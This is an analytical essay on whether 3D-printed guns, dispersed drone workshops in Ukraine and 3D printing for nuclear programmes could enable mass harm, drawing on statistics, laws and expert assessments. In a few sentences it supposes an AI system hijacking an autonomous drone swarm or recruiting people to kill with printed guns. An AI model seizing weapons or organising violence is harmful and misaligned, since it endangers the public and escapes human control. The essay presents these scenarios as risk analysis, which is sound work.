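American police recovered 92,702 suspected ghost guns between 2017 and 2023, according to the Justice Department. The yearly figure rose from 1,629 to 27,490. The government linked these guns to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent crimes, States Newsroom reports. Lieb notes that the official report did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers.

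The totals also need care because they come from guns that police asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace. The ATF warns in *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* that these guns are not a random sample and that not all of them were used in crimes. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, calculates that ghost guns made up 3.2 percent of all traced guns over the seven years and 5.4 percent in 2023. He was writing for a gun-rights group, but the official totals support his arithmetic. No one knows how many ghost guns Americans own. *Privately made firearm in the US* (2026) reports what its researchers believe is the first nationally representative survey to ask.

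Kits spread before printed guns did, and by 2021 ghost guns made up about 20 percent of the crime guns recovered in California, according to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*. In August 2022 a federal rule began to require serial numbers and background checks for nearly complete kits, and California passed strict laws of its own. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that ghost-gun recoveries in California fell by more than 23 percent between their 2021 peak and 2023, much more steeply than recoveries of other crime guns.

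The fall suggests that restricting a product can work when a few companies sell it. But recoveries of printed guns rose tenfold between 2020 and 2024 in Everytown's 20 cities, and some buyers probably switched from kits to printers. In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), Nick Suplina of Everytown compares the growth of printed guns to the early growth of kits.

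The Supreme Court upheld the federal rule on gun kits in 2025. But in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide* (2026), a federal judge permanently barred the government from enforcing parts of it against the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The order also covers future members, so the number of people it protects could grow.

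### Extra guns or replacements

A printed gun adds to the danger only if its owner would otherwise have had no gun, or a less deadly one. If people print guns because they cannot get them any other way, printed guns should be more common where gun laws are strict, and there is some evidence of this. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found about 0.02 cases per 100,000 people in the United States, 0.04 in New Zealand, 0.06 in Australia and 0.10 in Canada. In New York City, which has some of the strictest gun laws in the United States, police recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024. David Pucino, a lawyer at the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, told NPR that numbers are growing fastest in the places with the strongest laws.

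Police cases are a weak basis for comparing printed guns between countries. In much of the United States it is legal to print a gun for personal use, so many American printed guns never lead to a police case. In Australia, making the same gun is a crime. Canadian and American police also announce the printed guns they find more readily than most European forces do.

Most European countries have strict laws, yet fewer than 0.01 cases per 100,000 people. Underreporting and the black market may each explain some of this. Prothom Alo's *Europe's police keep wary eye on threat from 3D-printed guns*, a news agency story from a few years ago, puts the price of an illegal Kalashnikov rifle in France at €500 to €1,500. The printed hybrids that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found for sale in Europe cost €900 to €2,500. At those prices, a criminal with the right contacts has little reason to buy a printed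 gun.

Printing therefore matters most to people who can't buy a gun legally and don't know anyone who would sell them one illegally. Teenagers are one example. In Maryland, police investigating two high-school students who had taken guns to school found a 3D printer and several firearms at their homes. Extremists who want to avoid attention are another example. *Printing Terror* lists avoiding attention as one of four motives, along with ideology, adding to a stock of conventional guns, and making money. For people in these groups, a printed gun is more likely to be an extra gun than a replacement for one they would have got another way.

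Civil wars can also create demand that ordinary gun suppliers do not meet. Schaufelbühl and colleagues cite reports that anti-government forces in Myanmar have used printed hybrids, and a video that appears to show one in combat.

Studies of deaths have so far dealt with ghost guns as a whole. NYU GPH's *New Research* (2026) reports that New York University researchers found higher firearm suicide rates in California where police recovered more ghost guns. Gothamist's *Ghost guns tied to higher suicide rates but not homicides* (2026) reports that they found no such link with homicides. This would make sense if violent criminals mostly used ghost guns in place of other guns, while some people at risk of suicide would not otherwise have had a gun. But the link does not prove that ghost guns caused the suicides, and the data combine printed guns with kits.

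National trends do not show how printed guns have affected gun deaths either. Everytown notes that gun homicides and total recoveries of crime guns were falling while recoveries of printed guns rose, but there are too few printed guns to have had much effect on either trend. On present evidence, printed guns have probably replaced other guns more often than they have added to the total, and the number of extra deaths is unknown.

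### The laws of 2026

Seven states passed relevant laws in 2026. The laws in the table come mainly from States Newsroom's June survey and Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026), with California's added.

| State | Date in 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | January | Bans sales of guns without serial numbers and requires numbers on homemade guns |
| New Jersey | Early in the year | Bans unlicensed people from possessing files for printing guns |
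| Washington | March | Bans printing or milling certain guns and conversion devices, and restricts the files |
| Virginia | April | Bans making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers |
| Colorado | May | Bans using 3D printers to make guns, gun parts and large magazines, except by licensed firms |
| New York | 27 May | Requires blocking technology in printers once the state has written rules |
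| California | 26 September | Requires blocking technology if an industry standard appears |

A similar bill failed in Minnesota. Laws against design files face a free-speech objection, since a design is information that people can email or post online. In February 2026 a federal appeals court sided with New Jersey against Defense Distributed, ruling that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional computer code. Even laws that courts uphold cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded or that are stored on servers abroad.

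New York and California have tried to regulate the printers instead. Both laws define blocking technology as technology that prevents a printer from starting any job until software has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or certain gun parts.

New York's version was part of the state budget, which the governor signed on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The timetable is in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026):

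1. Within 90 days of the section taking effect, state agencies must convene a working group of experts.
2. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards for the software.
3. The state then has nine months to write the rules.
4. One year after the rules appear, nobody may sell or deliver a printer in New York without blocking technology.

If the timeline began at signing and each step takes all the time allowed, the ban will begin around the middle of 2029. If the group decides that blocking is not technically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

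The law covers computer-controlled mills as well as 3D printers. It lets the state build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with companies that write the software. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out the sales ban, which exempts buyers who have both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves. According to Barros Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, the budget also made it a felony to make a ghost gun, or to distribute gun-printing code without those licences.

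California's law, AB 2047, depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If a standard existed at the first check and the department took the full two years, the ban would start in mid-2030. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never take effect.

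An earlier draft of the law set a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, according to 3D Printing Industry's *California Bill Targeting 3D Printed Firearms Passes Assembly*. In June the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) was still considering a version that made it a crime to disable the software to make guns. Legislators removed both provisions, so the final law makes it unlawful to sell a printer without blocking technology but sets no penalty of its own. They also removed an exemption for industrial printers, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). Printers used only to make props for films and other entertainment remain exempt.

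People who already own a printer can keep using it. *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, but this seems true only while they stay with the same owner. The ban covers anyone who sells a printer or transfers it for payment, so once it takes effect it would apparently apply to used printers too. New York's wording is just as broad.

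As of December 2026, neither state requires blocking technology in any printer. ASTM had no relevant standard in August, and Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, thinks it is very unlikely to write one. He campaigned against the bill in print, but he is right that its effect now depends on ASTM, which California does not control.

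### Can the software recognise a gun?

The software would compare the shape of each object with a library of known gun parts and block anything too similar. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, likens the software to a phone app that identifies a plant from a photograph. An employee of Physna, a company that sells software for comparing 3D shapes, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use.

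Supporters think blocking can work without stopping everyone. Barros Farrar explains that they expect most people with only a passing idea of making a gun to give up if a printer refuses the job. Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D Printed Guns* argues that the law can deter these people with little disruption to other users. Rules in two large states could also change the printers sold elsewhere, since so few companies make them. In July 2026, a group of American prosecutors asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to put blocking technology in every printer they sell in the United States, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge*.

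Fabbaloo replied that desktop printers can print only some of a firearm's parts. This is nearly true, since even "fully printed" guns contain a few other components. But the objection is weak, because in a gun built from a parts kit, the printed frame is the only part that American law would otherwise control.

A more serious problem is that many harmless objects are shaped like gun parts. A gun barrel is a tube, like a pipe, and Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points to an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a conversion device. A stricter program would block more hooks and pipes, while a more lenient one would miss guns whose designers had altered the shape.

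Neither side in Lieb's report gives a measured error rate, and neither law sets one. Because gun parts are rare, even a very accurate program would block more harmless objects than gun parts. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 99 percent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else. In a million jobs, it would catch 99 of the 100 gun parts and block 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99 percent of the blocked jobs would be mistakes. To reduce that share to half, the software could wrongly block only about one harmless job in 10,000.

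California's earlier draft required the state to consider both false positives and false negatives, and did not demand perfect detection. The rate of false positives affects safety as well as convenience, because owners annoyed by wrong refusals would have a reason to look for ways around the software.

Older printers will also remain in use. If Chinese exports to the United States continue at their 2025 rate, nearly 5 million more printers will arrive before New York's ban can start, most of them probably without blocking technology. People can also build printers from parts, as RepRap owners have done since 2008, and run them on software that anyone can change. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports the New York and California laws as a political statement but says the technology is "not going to work". He expects criminals to change their designs or print elsewhere.

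The effect on privacy depends on where files are checked. If printers send every file to an outside service, that service will see designs for unreleased products, private projects and medical devices. Checking files inside the printer would avoid this, but each machine would then need some form of the gun library, and New York wants to restrict access to it. The EFF also objected that the April draft of California's bill would have stopped owners from using other companies' software with their printers. The final law leaves such details to the Department of Justice. Barros Farrar adds that once printers check every file, governments or companies could extend the list to other things, such as copyrighted spare parts or the whistles that protesters have printed for demonstrations.

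Blocking is most likely to stop beginners with a new printer and no technical knowledge. They include many teenagers, who often would not otherwise have the gun they print, so even an imperfect system might prevent some deaths. It would do little to stop organised dealers, who have a financial reason to keep old machines running. Other investigative methods may work better against them. Australian researchers reported in 2026 that some printing plastics have distinctive chemical signatures, which could help police connect guns from the same workshop.

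### Why printed guns do not scale easily

Production is not the main limit on using printed guns for mass harm. One man said he received $21,000 in gift cards for handing in printed guns and parts at an American gun buyback, and that the materials had cost him about $50. The organisers then changed the rules. A print farm with thousands of machines could make such parts in very large numbers.

A printed gun does not make more guns, however, and it needs ammunition, which comes almost entirely from factories. Governments can restrict ammunition sales even when they cannot restrict the gun. Each gun also needs somebody willing to fire it. The 92,702 ghost guns that American police recovered in seven years were linked to 1,692 homicide-related offences, or about one offence for every 55 guns. This is a great deal of harm, but many people caused it in separate crimes, and doubling the number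 of guns would not double the number of people who want to kill.

A single attacker with a printed gun can murder a prominent person or carry out a mass shooting, just as one with a factory-made gun can. To kill thousands of people with printed guns, an AI system or a malicious person would have to recruit and supply a small army, and any recruit could refuse or go to the police. Weapons that need no person at the scene, such as drones, would remove much of that difficulty.

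## Drones made in dispersed workshops

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has mass-produced drones that let a pilot attack from kilometres away. Much of the work has gone to small new firms instead of established arms factories. This effort is probably the largest test so far of whether many small workshops can mass-produce weapons.

The most common type is the first-person view (FPV) drone, which the pilot steers by watching live video from a camera on the aircraft. An FPV drone is usually destroyed in its attack, so an army needs a constant supply of them, as it does of shells.

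### From a few hundred to several million

Ukraine made a few hundred drones in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024, and expects to make about 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Other estimates are higher. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, puts this year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). These figures all come from people close to the war effort and do not all count the same types of drone. A range of 7 to 10 million a year seems reasonable.

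Even by the lowest figure, output has doubled about every 13 months since 2024, much faster than China's exports of 3D printers have grown. As with the printers, the growth comes from money, orders and new staff, and it stops when any of these runs short.

Small drones make up nearly all of Ukraine's drone output. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts long-range drone production at about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year, which is less than 2 percent of the total.

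State purchases are growing even faster than production. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that by October the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had ordered 5.5 times as many. The headline is wrong because the ministry was describing deliveries to one agency, not national production, and because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 percent.

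European governments pay for much of this. The European Union sent Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October, and another €15.4 billion of its defence support for 2026 was still unspent. Ukrainian officials say the country could make more than 30 million drones a year with enough allied money (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*).

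### What dispersal gains and costs

Small firms can develop a drone quickly, test it at the front and change it to suit the soldiers who use it. Because production is spread across many firms, Russia cannot stop it by destroying a single factory. Large plants are easier to find and hit, and Russian strikes damaged the Kharkiv Aviation Plant in October 2026.

But the industry now has more small firms than it can easily support. More than 1,300 defence companies, not all of them drone makers, share the available funding, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026). If they all made drones, each would make an average of about 15 a day. Nico Woods, a former US Navy officer who has advised the Ukrainian government on defence production, partly blames the way the army buys equipment. Individual commanders can place their own orders or accept donations, which keeps many small designs in production and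 leaves less money for the most promising producers.

Workers are scarce too, because many skilled people have left the country or are fighting. Dispersed workshops are still not safe, and Meduza reports that firms struggle to find space to expand because property owners do not want their buildings to become targets. Several companies have moved part of their work abroad. Ark Robotics, a maker of ground robots, now has its head office and a factory in Estonia, and others are setting up drone production in Britain and Germany.

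Ukraine's drone production has not given it a clear lead over Russia. Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures that RBC-Ukraine quotes, and it still has more weapons of other kinds than Ukraine does.

### Chinese parts

Ukrainian workshops can make frames and mounts, some of them on 3D printers, and can assemble motors, battery packs and some electronics. Nobody seems to have measured what share of a typical drone is printed, but the share probably matters little, because plastic parts are cheap and have never been the ones in short supply.

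The parts that are hard to make come from larger industries. For *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, Kullab (2026) spoke to a dozen Ukrainian manufacturers, who said that magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still come largely from China. Explosives come from the ammunition industry. Russia's plans for 2026 include 7.8 million warheads for various types of drones, so making the warheads requires an industry about as large as the one that makes the drones.

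In 2022 Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones, but it has since worked hard to replace them, according to Fulco in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*. Vyriy, which makes attack drones, bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukrainian suppliers. The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026.

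Both figures make Ukraine look more independent than it is. Kullab notes that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China and sent on. Parts made in Ukraine can also depend on imports, since the motors need foreign magnets and copper and the batteries need foreign cells. The share of its own parts that a RepRap prints is misleading in the same way.

For example, Ukrainian firms design the thermal cameras that let pilots see at night, but have to import the sensors and lenses. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, which develops cameras for drones, estimates that Ukraine needs 4 million thermal sensors a year, while Europe makes about 600,000 and uses most of them itself. He said the cameras can't be made without the 5 percent that still comes from China.

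China has been tightening its export controls on drones and related equipment for several years, saying that it does not want to prolong the war. The controls have raised prices, caused delays and pushed Ukrainian firms towards middlemen in other countries, but they have not stopped supplies from reaching Ukraine. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine also obtained an exemption from EU rules so that it could buy Chinese drone components.

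A complete break would reduce production much more. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, said that buying everything from Western suppliers instead could make drones up to 60 percent more expensive and cut output by roughly as much. A 60 percent cut would reduce 7 million drones to 2.8 million, which is still more than Ukraine made in 2024. His estimate assumes that Western firms could supply enough of every part, but they can't currently supply enough thermal sensors.

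So export controls can slow a dispersed weapons industry without stopping it, at least when the buyer is a government with rich allies and the parts are also used in toys, phones and electric bicycles. China also has not tried to cut off Ukraine completely. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told Kullab that China could send more parts to Russia while restricting supplies to the West.

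### Hits, casualties and pilots

Drones have become the main weapon of the war. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributes 95 percent of battlefield strikes to them (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Their share of casualties can differ, because many strikes hit vehicles or equipment and some shells and bombs injure many people at once.

The best available count of casualties comes from ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news agency. Its *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from attack drones between the start of 2026 and late October. At 7 to 10 million drones a year, Ukraine would have made 5.8 to 8.2 million in that time, or 19 to 27 for each casualty. Casualties include the wounded, so the number of drones for each death is higher.

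The figures for June are similar. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets that month and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 soldiers. A month's production is roughly 580,000 to 830,000 drones, which would mean one hit for every three or four drones produced and one casualty for every seven hits. These ratios are only a rough guide to losses, since some drones never attack, others return and strike again, and the army does not use every drone in the month it receives it.

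Russia has adapted to drones by attacking in smaller groups. RBC-Ukraine quotes Firsov as saying that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and now have two to four. A drone that strikes a smaller group can hit fewer soldiers, so casualties do not rise in proportion to the number of drones.

Drones also take a lot of human work. Ukraine has a separate military branch for them, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, it has 2.5 percent of the armed forces' personnel and makes 35 percent of the hits on enemy targets. This is probably partly due to training and experience, although specialised units may also receive better equipment. If the armed forces have about 900,000 people, the branch has about 22,500. A 35 percent share of June's hits would be 70,000, or about three per member that month.

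Jamming drowns out the radio signals between pilot and drone, and a drone that loses contact with its pilot usually misses. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to want drones that can do more by themselves.

Some drones can already follow a target that a pilot has picked, even if the signal fails. Full autonomy, in which the drone also searches for and chooses its targets, seems to have changed the war much less so far. Firsov describes commanders who watch the front through video from reconnaissance drones, then send attack drones after the people they see. The clearest signs of change are in development. Powers reports that Britain has signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Swarmer, a company of Ukrainian origin now based in Texas, is developing software for autonomous drones.

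If that work succeeds, the supply of pilots will no longer limit the number of attacks. Production would matter more, as would the willingness of a much smaller number of people to order attacks. One person might be enough to launch thousands of attacks with an autonomous swarm, whereas every shooting with a printed gun requires someone willing to carry it out.

### Groups without an industry behind them

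Armed groups have used drones for about a decade, on a far smaller scale. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an essay by Turchin from around 2018, mentions that Islamic State attacked troops with adapted consumer drones, and that attackers in Syria sent 31 homemade drones, by Turchin's count, against a Russian military base. The homemade drones cost about $200 each and reportedly did millions of dollars' worth of damage.

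That was a high return on about $6,000, but Ukraine now makes 31 drones every two or three minutes. Neither Islamic State nor the Houthi movement in Yemen had a supply chain of its own. Islamic State bought finished drones made for hobbyists and photographers. The Houthis have used much larger drones against ships and cities, but have relied heavily on designs and parts from Iran.

A group that buys parts in small numbers is hard to spot among millions of ordinary customers. But to build hundreds of thousands of drones, it would need the same magnets, battery cells and sensors that Ukraine struggles to buy, along with explosives, warehouses and trained people. It would also have to hide from the police where it operated, whereas Ukraine's workshops hide only from a foreign enemy and sell to their own government.

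Stealing or buying drones may be a more realistic way to get large numbers of them than making them. If one in a thousand of Ukraine's drones went missing, at least 7,000 a year would end up in other hands. Turchin cites a warning by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues that terrorists could one day buy thousands or even millions of killer drones on black markets. Large wars often leave surplus weapons when they end, so controlling stocks in Ukraine and Russia may matter more than controlling workshops.

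### Turchin's calculation

Turchin takes his title from a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the film, small drones recognise particular people and kill them. Turchin asks whether such weapons could cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction.

Turchin begins with a deliberately simple model in which 10 billion people have no defences and each drone kills one person without fail. At $30 each, the price of the cheapest camera drones when he wrote, the drones would cost $300 billion, excluding transport. He considers this too much even for a superpower and concludes that the drones of 2018 were not a global threat.

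He then asks what would make them one. He takes $100 billion as the most that a superpower would spend on a single weapon, so each drone could cost no more than $10. Mass production might achieve this. He uses a standard rule for economies of scale, in which a thousandfold rise in production cuts the cost of each unit to a seventh. In symbols,

c = c₀ × k^(−0.28)

where c₀ is the original cost and k is the factor by which production has grown. Each doubling of production lowers the cost by about 18 percent. Starting from a little under $10, Turchin arrives at about $1.30 for each drone, which would put tens of billions of them within a budget of $100 billion.

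A low price is only one of his conditions. The drones would have to reach people over very long distances and get past defences. Somebody would have to build them in huge numbers and turn them against civilians, whether through a world war, an uncontrolled arms race, hacking or a mistake. Superintelligent AI would also have to arrive at least several years after small drones that can find their own targets, because otherwise the AI would be the greater danger.

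Turchin is pessimistic about defence. He finds that nets, guns, lasers, jamming, bunkers and defensive drones are each expensive, short in range or able to protect only a few people. Defences also tend to arrive after the weapon they are meant to stop. Even so, he puts the chance of human extinction from drones at only about 1 percent, though this figure is his judgement and does not follow from the model. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe that also involves nuclear or biological weapons.

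### Turchin's numbers and the war

The war has confirmed some of his expectations. Drones are cheap, armies want them by the million, and production has grown very quickly. But production is still far below the scale he needs, as the table shows.

| Yearly output | Where the figure comes from | Years needed to make 10 billion drones |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Ukraine's expected production in 2026 | 1,430 |
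| 20 million | Zelensky's target | 500 |
| 30 million | What Ukraine says it could make with allied money | 330 |

If Ukraine's output kept doubling every 13 months, it would reach 10 billion a year in a little under 12 years. Nothing suggests that it will, since the industry is already short of workers, capital and sensors. Turchin also thought tens of billions of small military drones might be possible in the 2020s, which looks very unlikely with three years of the decade left after 2026.

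He also overestimates how efficient the drones would be. His model uses one drone per victim, although he expects it to take hundreds for each person in a bunker or a warship. In Ukraine the ratio is about 19 to 27 drones per person killed or wounded. At that rate, 10 billion casualties would take 190 to 270 billion drones, which would cost $1.9 to $2.7 trillion even at $10 each. The ratio would probably be lower in a massacre, because unprotected civilians are much easier to hit than soldiers who hide, jam signals and shoot back. It would still be well above one, because some drones would fail and some people would run indoors.

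Prices have not come close to $10 either. The drones used in Syria cost 20 times as much, and Powers puts the price of interceptors, which shoot down other drones, at just under $2,000. By Turchin's rule, each drone should have become about 30 percent cheaper as Ukraine's production grew from 2 to 7 million, but a 60 percent rise in costs from giving up Chinese parts would more than cancel that saving. His rule describes a producer whose suppliers can always keep up, but if several large countries wanted the same weapon at once, its makers would soon face shortages.

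Turchin points out that a small drone contains many of the same parts as a smartphone, and the world makes more than a billion smartphones a year. An industry of that size could make 10 billion simple drones in under a decade if a government ordered it to. Only a state that controlled the large electronics factories, which are mostly in China and the rest of East Asia, could give such an order. Dispersed workshops could do the final assembly but would depend on those factories for parts.

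The war supports neither Turchin's pessimism about defence nor much confidence in it. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, reports that its cheap interceptors bring down drones like the Russian Geran, which is larger and flies much further. But Russia then introduced small jet-powered cruise missiles that were too fast for such interceptors, according to RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*. The paper argues that quick redesign ultimately depends on engineering skills that a country takes years to build. A government with those skills might catch up again, but a town with no interceptors would have little protection from the first attack.

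### Smaller catastrophes

A weapon can cause mass harm without threatening everyone. Ukraine's drones have already caused several hundred thousand casualties in a year. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* argues that some autonomous weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction, meaning that an attacker can kill more people simply by using more of them. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* adds that this would give great power to any one person who obtained many of them.

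Ukraine's drones kill on a large scale, but they depend on 1,300 companies, billions of euros, tens of thousands of soldiers and a steady supply of Chinese parts. A single person has none of these. Autonomous drones would remove the need for most of the soldiers, and a fully automated economy could remove the need for most of the workers. Until then, a private drone army would need a great many people to cooperate.

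Taking over an existing army would be easier than building one. Turchin thinks that hackers or an AI might do this. He thinks the AI would not have to be very intelligent, because a force of autonomous weapons would already contain everything needed to find and kill people. Most of Ukraine's drones would be of little use to a hijacker, because they belong to many separate units and soldiers have to prepare and launch each one by hand. Losing a centrally controlled swarm that was always ready to fly would be much more dangerous. Armies could reduce the danger by dividing control and requiring a person to release each group of drones, though both measures would slow them in a fight.

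Drones could also cause catastrophe through escalation. They can make it hard to tell who attacked, and Turchin fears that a false accusation could start a world war, or that a nuclear power might strike first if it thought a rival's drones could destroy its weapons. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke weigh the barriers and disincentives to using swarms for mass killing, and describe six ways AI in or around nuclear command systems could add to the risk of nuclear war. A few thousand drones might be enough to trigger a nuclear exchange, which would cause most of the deaths.

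## 3D printing and weapons of mass destruction

Guns and drones cause mass harm only when people use them in large numbers. A single nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people, so using a printer to help make one could lead to more harm than using a print farm to make gun frames. Policy researchers have debated this possibility since about 2015, and have asked similar questions about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons.

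The worry about 3D printing is that it could help a government run a secret weapons programme. Nobody in the debate argues that a printer could produce a complete nuclear weapon, according to Marco Fey of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt.

### The warning about digital files

Governments try to slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods abroad. A country that wants a bomb but cannot make all the specialised equipment has to buy some of it elsewhere. Each order gives a supplier, a customs officer or an intelligence service a chance to notice the weapons programme.

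In *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), Volpe and Kroenig argued that 3D printing could make nuclear weapons programs harder to detect. They were concerned about build files, the data that tell a printer how to construct an object. Someone can email a file across a border, and a versatile printer at the other end could then make the part. Owning such a printer reveals little about its intended use, because the same machine can make parts for aircraft or medical implants. Volpe and Kroenig wanted the United States to lead an international response before the danger grew.

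A secret programme is more likely to escape notice if it makes fewer foreign purchases. Suppose it needs 20, and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The programme then has about a 12 percent chance of escaping notice. If printing cuts the number of purchases to ten, that chance rises to about 35 percent. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that buying the printer and its materials attracts no attention. Export controls on printers are meant to keep such purchases from going unnoticed.

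### Why others were less alarmed

Amy Nelson, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied the following month in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (Nelson, 2015). She argued that printed nuclear weapons were not imminent because governments already restricted the most sensitive materials, including in the form that printers use. Printed parts also needed a lot of skilled finishing, and manufacturers struggled to give them the same properties as conventionally made parts.

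Nelson thought conventional weapons were the more immediate problem. By the time Defense Distributed took its first handgun files offline in 2013, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. She agreed with Volpe and Kroenig that files would be hard to control, but pointed out that this was true for every kind of weapon. She wanted precise controls on the printers that mattered most rather than new international frameworks.

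Robert Kelley, a nuclear specialist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), was even more sceptical. In *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?* (2017), he concluded that printers offered few advantages to governments or anyone else trying to build a nuclear device in secret. He still advised European governments to watch for cases where printing could help someone get past existing barriers.

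The biggest obstacle to making a nuclear weapon with a 3D printer is getting the nuclear material. A printer can shape material, but it cannot enrich natural uranium to the level a weapon needs. Enrichment takes a large industrial plant, and governments guard the material that such plants have already produced.

Printed guns are also a poor guide to how nuclear designs would spread. Gun designs improved because many hobbyists printed them, fired them and shared corrections. Very few people could test a design file for a nuclear component, so someone who obtained one would have trouble telling whether it worked.

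### The assessments of 2018

European and American experts who met in Berlin in April 2018 thought the risks of 3D printing were still mostly theoretical and that export-control authorities were ahead of the technology, according to the Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018). Hoffman and Volpe were more worried about the decade ahead. They argued in *Internet of Nuclear Things* (2018) that as printers spread through the civil nuclear industry, smuggling networks might use them to get around export controls.

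SIPRI's *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, 2018) covers both controls on 3D printing and "intangible transfers of technology", meaning the movement of designs and know-how across borders without any physical object. Controls on the machines alone would not cover these transfers.

RAND, an American research organisation, warned that cheap local production could help states evade heavy sanctions. Its announcement, *3-D printing of weapons threatens security on global, national and personal level* (2018), argued that laws, treaties and police could do little to stop a "motivated, well-financed, organized actor" from eventually getting new technology, and that governments should concentrate on limiting the damage. That description fits a state or a rich organisation much better than a person with a printer at home. Even against a state,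 a control that only causes delay can be useful, because several years leave time for diplomacy.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Suckau (2025), in *Additive Manufacturing in the Military Technology Sector*, found that none of the feared scenarios, including printed weapons of mass destruction, had materialised as 3D printing matured and spread. This is good evidence about individuals and small groups, since an attack would be hard to miss, but weaker evidence about governments, because a successful secret programme would not appear in public sources.

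Suckau's explanation is mostly about cost and knowledge. Engineers have cast metal for thousands of years and know how it behaves, but they have much less experience with printed metal, whose strength can differ within and between layers. Thorough testing often destroys the part, so a manufacturer has to make extra copies to test.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reached similar conclusions about conventional weapons. For *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen (2026) interviewed 13 experts and found that armed forces and arms companies mainly print parts, with small drones the main exception. They say people print much less military equipment than is technically possible because of inconsistent quality, a shortage of skilled staff and slow production. Someone who has the printer, the material and the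 file may still be unable to make a usable part.

### A state programme and an individual

A government with a weapons programme already has engineers, workshops and money, so printing might remove one of its last few obstacles. Experts told Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen that printing can cut the wait for a military part from months to days. A secret programme could use that speed to try several versions of a part without ordering each one from abroad.

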